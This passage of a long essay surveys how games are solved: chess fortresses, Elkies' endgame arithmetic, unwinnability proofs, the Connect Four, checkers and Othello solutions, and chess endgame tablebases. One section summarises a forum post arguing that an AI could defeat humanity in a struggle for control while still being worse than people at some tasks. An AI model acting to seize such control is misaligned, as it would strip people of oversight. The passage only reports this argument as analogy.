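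Some networks do recognise fortresses from ordinary play without any search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a position from a game against Stockfish. The engine Leela Chess Zero, using a related transformer, had built a fortress in that game. In one pass, the network in the paper gave 93 per cent probability to the only drawing move and put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and evaluated the same position at +7, which normally means a certain win. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves of a game that ended in a draw. The network still put the chance of a loss at 21.5 per cent, which a proof that the fortress holds would rule out.

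### Adding up separate parts of the board

Reasoning can also settle positions that aren't blocked, if they divide into parts that don't affect each other. One example is a zugzwang like the one with two kings and two pawns, in which whoever has to move a king loses, but with more pawns elsewhere on the board. Both players will use up their spare pawn moves, and the first to run out must move their king. The extra pawns therefore form a separate game, which the last player to move wins.

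In *On numbers and endgames* (1996), the mathematician Noam Elkies showed how to add up such games. In his first example, White has one spare move in one column and four in another, and Black has two in a third. Counting White's moves as positive and Black's as negative gives 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so White wins whoever starts. If White starts, White makes three pawn moves and Black makes two. Black then has to move the king, while White still has two spare moves.

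Other groups of pawns are worth half a move. White's best move in such a group uses it up, while a move by Black leaves White with one free move. Elkies put two such groups on the board with one free move for Black. The sum is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so whoever starts loses. If White starts by using up one group, Black moves in the other, which gives White a free move. White and Black each spend their free move, and then White has to move the king and loses. Fractions and negative numbers can arise because the players have different moves, unlike in the games that the Sprague–Grundy theorem covers.

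Elkies applied the method to an ending between Schweda and Sika, played in Brno in 1929. Max Euwe, a former world champion, had shown with David Hooper that whoever moves first wins, but they found it hard to explain why. Elkies divided the board into three parts. The kings and central pawns form a zugzwang worth 0. The pawns on the two sides add up to an infinitesimal value that is not positive, negative or zero, which in this theory means that the first player wins.

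The method is more useful for explaining these endings than for playing them. Elkies says that a competent player can handle them on an ordinary board without it, and White did win the game in Brno. The method also seldom applies, since few chess positions divide this way. Larger boards have more room, and in *Higher Nimbers in pawn endgames on large chessboards*, Elkies later built pawn endings with parts that behave like large Nim heaps.

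This kind of arithmetic suits Go much better. Late in a game, stones that are safe from capture divide the board into small regions, and a move in one no longer affects the others. But moving is still worth something, and the theory works best when having to move is a burden. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe dealt with this by "chilling" the game, which means subtracting one point from a player's score for every move. The regions then have simple values, which a player can add up to work out who will get the last point. Elkies notes that this works in Go because a move is worth nearly the same amount throughout the late endgame, and that nobody had found a chess position that behaves similarly.

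### Proving that a side can never give mate

One program already proves that a player cannot give checkmate in some blocked positions from actual games. Under the FIDE rules, a player who runs out of time loses unless the opponent couldn't give checkmate by any sequence of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. Chess servers had not fully applied this exception because it was considered too hard to compute. *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022) presents a program that either finds a sequence in which both sides cooperate to reach mate or proves that none exists. Ambrona ran it on more than 3 billion games from the server Lichess and identified every game with the wrong result under this rule.

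The documentation for the current version, CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0*, gives an example in which White ran out of time and lost. A permanently locked wall of pawns divides the board, and Black's bishop cannot open it, so Black could not have given mate even with White's help. The program has settled every game lost on time in a set of more than 7 billion games, and it handles about 30,000 positions a second on one processor. It has reached an answer on every known legal position, but nobody has proved that it always will. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it unlikely that any fast method works on boards of every size.

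Ambrona's program wouldn't settle Penrose's position. White could still lose by taking a rook, and Black could lose by moving all the bishops away from c7, so mate is possible for both sides. Proving that a fortress holds requires both showing what can never happen and giving the defender a strategy, such as moving the king between e2 and f3.

### Whether Stockfish is a chess superintelligence

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a fortress to make a point about AI risk. Its author gives Stockfish an Elo rating of 3700, more than 800 points above the human record. Yet Stockfish evaluates a blocked position as winning for White even though White's extra rooks are useless and Black can draw by just moving the king. The author defines a chess superintelligence as one that understands the game better than every human in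 every situation, so Stockfish doesn't qualify, even though it beats everyone. The author argues that an AI could likewise defeat humanity in a struggle for control while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

One commenter replied that methods for detecting fortresses exist, but that Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in games between versions of the engine. Fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this flaw. The author agreed that the flaw was probably fixable, but saw it as a symptom of a deeper problem, that Stockfish evaluates positions piecemeal. People can solve some composed puzzles that run for a couple of hundred moves because every move is forced, but engines fail because there are too many branches to search. Another commenter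 accepted the point about AI but said that it didn't justify the title, and suggested "Dominant doesn't mean perfect".

The commenters' explanation fits the rest of the evidence, since programmers have been able to detect simple fortresses since the 1990s and have mostly chosen not to. We can therefore infer little from Stockfish's mistakes about what a superintelligence could do. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions, although Leela built the fortress in the game Monroe and Chalmers describe. Both may be true, because that fortress arose in normal play, while people usually compose positions like the one in the post to look unlike anything an engine has encountered.

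### How rare these positions are

In biscuit1953's forum thread *Blocked Position (No computer common sense)*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, said that some versions of it recognise a blocked draw immediately, then asked how often anyone had seen one. Stockfish's tests also suggest that fortresses rarely decide games, because detecting them would otherwise make an engine noticeably stronger.

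The best available figure comes from *Dead Draw Detector*, an earlier post about Ambrona's work. Among 5 million Lichess games won on time, Ambrona found 319 in which the winner could never have given mate, or about one in 15,700. This count includes positions without a pawn wall, such as those in which the few remaining moves are all forced. But it leaves out blocked games in which the players agreed to a draw before anyone ran out of time, and fortresses that hold only if the defender plays correctly, like Penrose's and the one Leela built against Stockfish. Such fortresses are probably more common.

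## Connect Four, checkers and Othello: games solved by computer

Fortresses are rare in chess, and in most positions the pieces move too freely for a short argument to show who wins. Such locked positions are also rare in Connect Four, checkers and Othello, yet computers have weakly solved all three. The Connect Four solution relied heavily on proved rules. In checkers and Othello, knowledge of the game mostly helped to decide what to search first.

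### Odd and even threats in Connect Four

Connect Four players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column. The first player to get four discs in a straight line wins, and a full board without such a line is a draw. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions (4,531,985,219,092, according to Rare Pike's *Connect Four is Solved*).

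In the master's thesis *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) calls the first player White and the second Black, letters the columns a to g, and numbers the rows from the bottom. A *threat* is an empty square that would complete a line of four for one of the players. A threat's value depends largely on whether its row is odd or even.

Suppose Black needs only b2 to complete a line, and column b is still empty. White avoids b1 for as long as possible. When the other six columns are full, they hold 36 discs, so it is White's turn. White must play b1, and Black wins at b2.

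White benefits from threats in odd rows. Suppose White needs only b3 to win, and column b contains one disc. When the other columns are full, there are 37 discs on the board, so it is Black's turn. Black has to play b2, and White wins at b3. This works even if Black also has a threat at e2 and column e is empty. Once the other five columns are full, Black can delay b2 by playing e1, but White blocks at e2, the players fill the rest of column e, and Black has to play b2. A player who knows this can sometimes tell twenty moves in advance who will win.

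### A short proof for boards with six columns

Black can control which squares each player gets by always playing in the column White has just used. White then gets every square in rows 1, 3 and 5, and Black gets every square in rows 2, 4 and 6. This plan loses from an empty board because White completes a line along the bottom row.

On a board with six columns and any even number of rows, a small change fixes the problem. The first time White plays in either of the two middle columns, Black plays in the other one. After that, Black answers in the column White has just used. If that move filled a middle column, Black answers in the other middle column instead. Black gets every even-row square in the four outer columns and at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row.

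White can't complete a line of four against this strategy. Black's replies break up every vertical line. Every horizontal line includes both middle squares of its row and two outer squares. Black holds one of the middle squares in odd rows and the outer squares in even rows. Every diagonal line also includes two outer squares, one of which is in an even row, so Black holds that square.

This proves that Black can at least draw on infinitely many boards. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) counts 69,173,028,785 positions on the 6×6 board alone. Allis's program had shown that Black can draw on the 6×6 and 6×8 boards, and he found the general strategy when he looked into why.

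### Nine proved rules

The program, VICTOR, uses nine rules, each of which lets a player prevent certain lines of four. Allis proved that every rule is correct. Three of them, as Black would use them, are:

- **Claimeven:** Black waits for White to play in an odd row, then takes the square directly above. This blocks every White line through the upper square.
- **Baseinverse:** If two squares are both available now, Black takes one as soon as White takes the other. This blocks every White line that needs both.
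- **Before:** Black has an unfinished line of four. If White takes one of its empty squares, Black takes the square directly above. White therefore can't complete a line that needs all the squares directly above the empty ones, unless Black has already won.

The standard board has 69 possible lines of four. VICTOR lists every way of applying the rules in the current position and looks for a combination that blocks every line White could still complete. The rules in the combination must never require two different replies to the same move. For example, if White plays b1, a Baseinverse on a1 and b1 requires Black to play a1, but a Claimeven on column b requires b2, so Black can't rely on both.

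If VICTOR finds a combination of rules that blocks all of White's lines, Black can at least draw by following it. If even one line remains unblocked, the result is inconclusive, because stopping that line might force Black to abandon the other rules. White can use the same method after creating an odd threat. If the rules block all of Black's lines on the rest of the board, Black eventually has to play below the threat.

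VICTOR evaluates a position this way in 0.01 to 10 seconds, without playing out any moves. This is reasoning rather than search, because a successful combination covers every possible continuation.

### What the rules could not settle

The rules are enough to show that Black can at least draw if White starts anywhere except the centre column. VICTOR needed only a good first reply for Black and one combination of rules for each opening. These proofs also work on every board with seven columns and an even number of rows.

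The centre opening is harder. On a board with only four rows, Allis suggested moves for Black by hand, and VICTOR evaluated about thirty positions to prove that Black can draw. On the standard board, the number of positions soon grew too large for Allis to suggest moves by hand, so he had VICTOR search ahead and apply the rules to the positions it reached. VICTOR proved that White wins by starting in the centre, using about 350 hours of computing time on the winning lines. With a database of half a million positions and the nine rules, it could then win every game as White.

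James Allen had announced the same result 15 days earlier, as Tromp notes in *John's Connect Four Playground*. Allen's brute-force program checked about 6 billion positions. Even at 0.01 seconds per position, VICTOR could have evaluated only 126 million in 350 hours. The rules therefore reduced the number of positions by a factor of at least 48, although each one took much longer to evaluate.

More rules might have reduced the search further, but Allis expected diminishing returns. He had added the last two after finding positions that the others missed, and thought they probably made little difference. The hardest positions were those in which both players had chances and the outcome depended on immediate threats. Human judgement was unreliable there too. Two expert players had believed that Black could at least draw. At one point Allis preferred his own move for White to the one VICTOR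 suggested, and had the program analyse his first. After a long search, it showed that his move threw away the win, which VICTOR's move would have kept.

### Complete tables for Connect Four

Allis estimated in 1988 that a table of every Connect Four position would take at least 4 terabytes, which was unrealistic at the time. Tromp later used about 40,000 hours of computing time to work out whether each position with eight discs on the board was a win, loss or draw. A program can search from any of these positions to the end of the game in seconds, so Connect Four was effectively strongly solved.

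Böck went further and produced a complete table of wins, draws and losses. The 89.6-gigabyte table took a single processor core 47 hours to build. The program applied backward induction to whole sets of positions at once. It represented each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board that leads to "in the set" or "not in the set". Positions can share parts of the network, so one operation can evaluate a huge number of them together.

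This method is partly search and partly reasoning, and its success depends on how much the positions have in common. A diagram with about 60 million questions can describe all 4.5 trillion possible positions. Describing who wins takes far more questions, over 1.1 billion for positions with 27 discs alone, because the results are much less regular than the simple rules that determine which positions are possible. The table also shows that White wins narrowly, completing a line only with the 41st of the 42 discs against the best defence.

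### Why a proof has to answer every reply

Allis imagined an oracle that could give the best move in any position but not the outcome. If its moves are right for both players, a single game that follows them ends in the result of perfect play. But if the oracle is reliable only for White, proving that White wins requires checking every possible Black move at each turn.

A game that lasts eight turns, four for each player, with ten possible moves on every turn, can be played in 10^8, or 100 million, ways. If White always knows the best move, White can prove that these moves guarantee a certain result by considering only one move on each of White's turns, but all ten of Black's replies. That leaves 10^4, or 10,000, games to check.

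This shows that White can get at least that result. To show that White can't do better, the proof also needs a strategy for Black, with one reply to each of White's ten moves on every turn. That adds 10,000 games. The two sets have one game in common, in which both players follow their strategies, so the total is 19,999.

Knuth and Moore established this minimum for game trees in general in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975). With *w* moves available on every turn and *d* turns, a search must examine at least *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down. Alpha-beta pruning reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first. Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that, away from the main line, such a search alternates between positions where it tries one move and positions where it tries them all.

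Perfect judgement therefore reduces 100 million games to about 20,000, roughly twice the square root. It can't reduce them to a single eight-move game, because knowing White's best move doesn't remove any of Black's choices. Doubling the length of the game to 16 turns raises the minimum number of games to about 200 million.

Good programs already get much of this benefit. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) studied programs for chess, checkers and Othello in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* Where one good move was enough to end the search of a position, the first move the programs tried was usually good enough over 90 per cent of the time, though less often near the bottom of the tree. Earlier researchers had reported that four chess programs searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. These searches went to a fixed depth and were not complete proofs, but they suggest that a perfect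 choice of moves would not save much more.

A proof for a real game can be smaller than the formula's minimum, however, because the formula counts a position again each time a different order of moves leads to it. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising these repeats made the minimum about four times smaller for chess at a depth of nine turns, and nine times smaller for checkers at fifteen. Proofs can also shrink because the number of available moves varies. A chess player who keeps giving check leaves the opponent few replies, so choosing well among several winning moves can make the proof shorter. Plaat and colleagues couldn't calculate the true minimum, because there are too many possible proofs to compare.

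A proof can also avoid the limit if one argument covers many replies, as Claimeven does in Connect Four. Black's answer to a move in one column doesn't depend on the other columns, so the proof doesn't need a separate branch for every order in which White might play.

### Checkers

The checkers proof relied on far more search and far less knowledge. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) combined two computations to solve a game with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. One worked backward from the end of the game to create endgame tables, which give the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The other searched forward from the start until it met those tables. Players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and most lines of play soon reach positions in the tables.

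The team started in 1989 and finished the tables for eight pieces in 1996, then stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. When they resumed in 2001, faster computers could repeat those seven years of work in a month. They completed the ten-piece tables in 2005 and, in late April 2007, the proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) puts the time from start to finish at 18 and a half years.

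The first few moves of the proof follow the pattern that Knuth and Moore described. Black, who moves first in checkers, has seven opening moves. To show that one of them guarantees a draw, the team had to consider all seven of White's replies, but to show that the other six don't win, they needed only one good reply to each. They had to solve just 19 of the roughly 300 possible sequences of three moves.

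Judgement guided the search, but the finished proof does not rely on it. The team's program, Chinook, estimated how good each position was. The search first treated any position with a high enough score as a win, completed an outline of the proof on that assumption, and then raised the required score. It repeated this until no assumptions were left. Human experts also supplied one line of best play as a starting point.

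After finishing the proof, the team removed everything it didn't need. The forward search had sent 15.1 million positions for detailed analysis, and the final proof needed 3.3 million of them. Knowing in advance which positions were needed would therefore have reduced that part of the work by a factor of about 4.6, or more if different moves lead to a shorter proof.

Each position sent out required a search of roughly 10 million more, so the team estimated that the forward search covered about 10^14 positions. Including the tables, they examined about one position in 3.6 million. The proof covers only what a player needs to avoid losing. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) wrongly reported that computers had examined all 5 × 10^20 positions and stored the best move for each.

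The team also estimated that alpha-beta pruning alone would have had to search about 8^23.5, or 10^21, positions, assuming eight choices on each of 47 turns and perfect move ordering. The actual forward search was ten million times smaller. Much of the saving probably came from the tables, which ended lines of play early, and from recognising positions already reached by a different order of moves.

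Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the result was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof", since nobody could check every calculation. The team verified its results repeatedly, and others independently confirmed some of them.

### Othello

Othello is larger still, with an estimated 10^28 positions. Players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

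In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa used a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello engines, on a supercomputer at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. The game starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and a legal move, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position, and had Edax estimate the result of each one. An algorithm then picked out 2,587 positions whose estimates, if correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw.

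To prove the prediction for each of the 2,587 positions, another algorithm selected later positions, with 36 empty squares, whose results would be enough, and Edax searched those to the end of the game. When the predicted result for one of these later positions was wrong, the algorithm used the true result to make a new selection. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. All 2,587 predictions were correct, so Othello is a draw.

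Takizawa said the solution only just meets the standard for weakly solving a game. The resulting player looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest, which sometimes takes a lot of computation. It never loses, but it might not exploit a blunder. Takizawa proposed the term "semi-strongly solved" for a game in which a program can also always exploit blunders, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) applies the idea to Connect Four and to Othello on a 6×6 board. Takizawa also published the software and raw results, so others can repeat any part of the calculation. Most of the calculation ran on computers with error-correcting memory, and Takizawa considered it extremely unlikely that a hardware error had changed the result.

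The number of positions examined in each game compares as follows:

| Game and method | Possible positions | Positions examined | Share | Kind of solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, brute force (1988) | 4.5 × 10^12 | about 6 × 10^9 | 1 in 750 | Weak |
| Connect Four, rules and search (1988) | 4.5 × 10^12 | at most 1.3 × 10^8 | at most 1 in 36,000 | Weak |
| Connect Four, complete table (2025) | 4.5 × 10^12 | all, in sets | all | Strong |
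| Checkers (2007) | 5 × 10^20 | about 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 in 3.6 million | Weak |
| Othello (2023) | about 10^28 | about 1.5 × 10^18 | 1 in 7 billion | Weak |

A search may examine the same position more than once, so the true shares for the weak solutions could be smaller. Even so, the checkers and Othello searches each examined thousands of times more positions than the square root of the number of possible positions. Knuth and Moore's square root applies to the number of ways to play the game, not the number of positions.

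Much of the computing time for Othello went on positions that Edax already estimated to be clearly won for one side. A proof has to include them because it must cover the opponent's bad moves as well as the good ones. Takizawa still had to have these positions searched, because Edax's estimates aren't proofs and can be badly wrong for positions that seldom arise in real games. In Connect Four, Allis's rules can settle some clearly won positions without playing them out, because each rule has been proved.

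## Chess endgames with few pieces: perfect play stored in tables

The checkers team combined a search forward from the start of the game with tables built by working backward from the end. In chess, only working backward is practical so far. The resulting tables give perfect play for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, so people can check their rules for these endings against the correct results.

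### Working backward from checkmate

Programmers build endgame tables by *retrograde analysis*, which applies backward induction to a list of positions instead of a game tree. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells an explanation he got in the early 1980s from Ken Thompson, the computer scientist who also found the Chomp bar with two winning moves. Thompson's example was king and queen against king and rook. If White has the queen, the program works like this:

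1. List every legal position with these four pieces. There are about 1.9 million.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate with a 0.
3. Take back one White move from each of these, in every possible way, and mark the resulting positions 1. White can give mate at once in all of them.
4. Find the positions in which Black has at least one legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position. Mark them 2.
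5. Keep alternating between steps 3 and 4, with higher numbers each time, until nothing changes.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king on c8. If it is Black's turn, the king can go to b8 or d8. The queen then mates on b7 or d7, respectively, so each of those positions gets a 1 and the starting position gets a 2. If White's king is on d5 instead and it is White's turn, White can move the king to c6, so that position gets a 3.

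When the marking stops, White can't force a win from any unmarked position. If it is White's turn, no move leads to a marked position. If it is Black's turn, at least one move leads to another unmarked position, or Black is in stalemate. Black can therefore always keep the game in unmarked positions. Running the same process from Black's checkmates finds Black's wins, and positions left unmarked by both processes are draws. Unlike the proof that uses a game tree, this works even if games can go on for ever.

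Thompson's program took half a day on a mainframe at Bell Laboratories. It marked more than 1.7 million positions with numbers up to 61, so the player with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win the rook or give mate. The program treated all drawing moves as equal, and Friedel reports that it would sometimes give up its queen for the rook when the position was still a draw afterward.

Captures and promotions lead to positions outside the list, so a program needs the tables for those endings first. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 endings with eight pieces. Builders check a finished table by testing whether each entry agrees with the entries one move away.

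### What the tables cover in late 2026

In 2012, a supercomputer at Moscow State University produced seven-piece tables that give the number of moves to mate and take up 140 terabytes. Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed a smaller set, Syzygy, in 2018. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced it as the first free seven-piece set. Syzygy gives the result of every position and the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Endings with up to seven pieces are therefore strongly solved, except for the few positions in which a player can still castle.

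| Pieces | Legal positions | Size of Syzygy tables | Bits per position | Longest known win, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 0.98 GB | 0.30 | 115 |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 160 GB | 0.34 | 243 |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18.4 TB | 0.35 | 517 |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10^16 | about 2,000 TB (estimate) | about 0.4 | 584 |

The last column counts moves until mate, or until a capture or promotion that keeps the win. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains why Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on these tables for two decades, prefers this to counting moves to mate. The longest seven-piece mate takes 549 moves, but White spends the first six promoting a pawn to a knight, and the difficult part comes afterwards. The records up to seven pieces led people to expect an eight-piece win of over 1,000 moves, but Bourzutschky worked through the eight-piece endings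 without pawns and found no win longer than 584 moves.

The six-, seven- and eight-piece records all ignore the fifty-move rule and the automatic draw after 75 moves. In real chess, a position that needs 517 moves without a capture or pawn move is a draw. In 1988, after tables had shown that fifty moves weren't always enough, FIDE allowed 75 for six endings, but it went back to fifty for all endings in 1992.

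Bourzutschky and Lichess made a large group of eight-piece endings available in 2025. In each of these positions, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other in the same column, so neither can promote until there is a capture. Every move without a capture leads to another position in the group, and every capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so Bourzutschky could ignore the other eight-piece endings. The group has about 5 × 10^14 positions, 1.3 per cent of the eight-piece total, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. One of these endings comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts had needed about thirty years to establish that Black could draw only by moving the bishop to h1, and the table confirmed it.

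The complete set of eight-piece tables is much further off. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Koistinen and syzygy (2026) discuss how to build it. De Man, who posts as syzygy, counts 2,520 tables and estimates that one machine would need "many decades". At a month each, the 792 tables with exactly one pawn would take 66 years. Many of the tables don't depend on each other, so a large group of machines could finish much sooner, but the set would also need about 2,000 terabytes of storage. De Man has started with easy cases, such as six knights against a lone king.

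### Endings that fit a few rules

King and rook against king is one of the easier endgames. White uses the rook to confine the black king to a rectangle and shrinks the rectangle whenever that is safe. If it isn't, White brings the king closer, and if that doesn't help either, White makes a waiting move with the rook. White also looks a couple of moves ahead for checkmate, and avoids stalemate and losing the rook. Ivan Bratko proved in the 1970s that a strategy of this kind always wins. It doesn't always give the quickest mate, which takes at most 16 moves, but it still counts as perfect because a perfect strategy only has to win.

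Rook against bishop is usually a draw, and one rule covers much of this endgame. The defending king is safe in a corner of the opposite colour to the bishop's squares, but in danger in a corner of the same colour.

Other endings need more elaborate rules. Alen Shapiro, a student of the British AI researcher Donald Michie, studied a white pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a black rook. He split the question of who wins into nine smaller ones and had a program learn a rule for each from examples. A person can still read the resulting set of rules, but it is much more complex than the handful White needs with a rook against a bare king.

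### Queen against rook

Queen against rook proved harder than strong players had thought when they had to play it against Thompson's table. In 1978 (some accounts say 1977), Thompson's chess machine Belle used the table to defend against Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. Browne started from one of the two positions that require the full 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he couldn't win within the fifty that the rules allow, and conceded a draw. He studied the ending, tried again from another position later that month, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

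Part of the winning method has been in books since 1777, when the French master Philidor published a position with White's king on c6 and queen on a5, and Black's king on b8 and rook on b7. If Black has to move, the rook must leave the king, and the queen can win it with a series of checks. For example, if the rook goes to b1, the queen checks on d8, d4, h8 and then h7, where it attacks both the king and the rook. If White has to move, the queen checks on e5 and a1 and then returns to a5, which brings back the same position with Black to move.

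The harder part is forcing Black into Philidor's position. One good defence puts the rook on the third row from the edge, between the two kings. White's best reply can be to pull the queen back to the middle of the board, which looks like a step backwards. Browne learned to make progress, and DavidMMIX notes in *Browne v Belle* that the last 16 moves of his win repeatedly used zugzwang to make Black give ground.

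Other elite players have failed too. Karpov and Kasparov couldn't beat the table in a hurried attempt in a press room. In a 2001 game against Boris Gelfand, Peter Svidler reached a position that he could have won in 13 moves, but he drew under the fifty-move rule. But Friedel tells of a guest, the 14-year-old Peter Leko, who failed one evening, worked out a strategy in bed in the dark, and then won with flawless play. This ending evidently has patterns that a strong player can learn, though most haven't.

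### Two bishops against a knight, and harder endings

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed to hold out against two bishops. For more than a century, theorists treated the ending as a draw if the defender could reach this supposed fortress. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the position is an obstacle, but Black cannot hold it forever. The bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate.

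Michie wanted to know whether a person could master such an ending by studying a table. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe how A. J. Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied two bishops against a knight and then took tests on it. He had mastered only part of the ending.

They then chose an ending they expected to be harder still, queen against two bishops, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had put the others off. But people ignore requests for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about what grandmasters can understand.

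Queen and pawn against queen can look stranger still. In 1974 E. A. Komissarchik and A. L. Futer built a table for positions with the pawn one step from promotion. Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reproduces a diagram of one winning line from it, in which White's king goes round the board more than once before the pawn can safely promote. Michie wrote that experts who had studied the result doubted that people would ever understand the detailed reasons for it.

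The grandmaster John Nunn was more optimistic, and expected further progress in explaining endings in human terms. He worked through more than twenty of Thompson's tables, looking for typical positions, recurring manoeuvres and common mistakes, and wrote three books about them between 1992 and 1995. The books teach people to play these endings much better, but they don't give a complete set of rules. A perfect strategy has to get every position right, including the hundreds of exceptions that a useful rule of thumb can have.

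### How well the tables compress

Compression can measure the patterns in a table without relying on people's ability to spot them. If a few rules were enough to produce every entry, a program could store the rules instead of the entries.

Recording a win, draw or loss takes about 1.6 bits per position if all three are equally likely and there is no pattern. The seven-piece Syzygy tables use only 0.35 bits per position, even though they also store distances, because similar positions tend to have the same result. For example, if White wins with the king on d4, White probably also wins with it on e4. The tables list similar positions next to each other and replace common sequences of values with short codes.

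The tables also save a lot of storage by leaving out information that a program can recover with a small search during play. If a capture settles the result, the table can store whatever value compresses best, because the program checks captures first. For distances, the table covers only one side's turn, and the program looks one move ahead when it is the other side's turn.

However, the tables don't compress better as the number of pieces grows. They need 0.30 bits per position with five pieces, 0.34 with six and 0.35 with seven. Their total size therefore grows about as fast as the number of positions, by a factor of more than a hundred from five pieces to six and again from six to seven. Rules that covered many endings at once should make the total size grow more slowly.

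Some other games compress far better. *Compressed Game Solving* (Considine, 2024) represents a set of positions as a *finite automaton*. The automaton works much like Böck's diagrams for Connect Four, but it reads the board one square at a time and moves between numbered states instead of answering yes-or-no questions. The method then does retrograde analysis on whole automata instead of individual positions.

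For Nim, the number of states in the automaton grows only in proportion to the number of heaps times their size. Ten heaps of a million counters need on the order of ten million states to represent about 10^60 positions. The automaton is this small because Bouton's rule exists, although nobody gave the program the rule. Considine also tested Breakthrough, a game in which each side has only pawn-like pieces and wins by getting one across the board. On a 6×6 board, one set of 9.5 × 10^13 lost positions fitted into 640,000 states, or about 12 million positions per byte. By comparison, the ten-piece checkers tables hold 154 positions per byte, and the seven-piece Syzygy tables hold about 23.

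Considine got much smaller savings on chess, although the automata still seemed to grow more slowly than the number of positions. The smaller savings don't rule out a pattern that the method can't express compactly. An automaton that reads the board row by row must remember every earlier square that could still matter, and a bishop or queen can connect squares at opposite ends of the board.

### Whether there is a pattern to find

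Dubuque conjectured that perfect chess is "essentially random" and that a huge endgame table may be the shortest description of perfect play among those that use limited computing resources. Without that limit, the table would not be the shortest, because a short program for retrograde analysis describes every table, however long it takes to run. The question is therefore whether some program is both much smaller than the table and fast.

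Michie suspected that such descriptions might exist but be too complicated for people to discover. Michie and Hayes-Michie called subjects like this "ultra-complex domains" and wanted machines to find the concepts and then teach them to human experts. They reported good progress with two programs by Stephen Muggleton that invented intermediate concepts from raw data, work that people had previously done.

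The length of the record wins isn't evidence for either view. In Nim, a player facing two equal heaps of a million counters can make the game last two million moves by taking one counter at a time, and the opponent wins by copying every move. A chess win of 500 moves might likewise consist of one manoeuvre repeated many times, or it might need a new idea every few moves.

The failures of grandmasters don't settle the question either, because both views predict them. The lines people find baffling are also harder than they need to be. A table that gives the quickest win will depart from a sensible plan to save a single move, whereas a player can choose a slower plan with fewer ideas. There may be a simple way to win even where the quickest way has no explanation. One way to look for it is to count how many moves keep the win at each turn. If several usually do, a simpler plan could exist,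 but if only one does for long stretches, every winning plan has to include those moves.

The steady number of bits per position is better evidence for Dubuque's view, but it applies only to patterns that the Syzygy format can exploit. The success of rules in the smaller endings is evidence against his view. It seems most likely that general principles cover most positions, but that the exceptions become too numerous for people to learn. It is much less clear whether the exceptions follow rules of their own.

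A small, fast program that gave the right result for every position with two bishops against a knight would show that this ending has a pattern, even if nobody understood the program. Researchers could check the program against the table, then try to teach its concepts to strong players and test those players as Michie tested Roycroft. If the players still failed after good teaching, that would support the view that humans can't grasp the pattern.

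As a further test, researchers could develop a program using only the seven-piece tables and then try it on eight-piece endings. If it needed little extra information to be exactly right, it would have captured something general about chess. If the corrections grew a hundredfold with each extra piece, it would be little better than another compressed table. Neural networks that evaluate endings without search provide a partial test, but high accuracy isn't enough, because correcting the remaining errors might take either one more rule or a list of billions of positions.

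It would be much harder to confirm that no pattern exists. A failed attempt to find one rules out only the method tried, and nobody knows how to prove that a particular chess table has no short, fast description.

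## Chess on larger boards: a proof that perfect play takes exponential time

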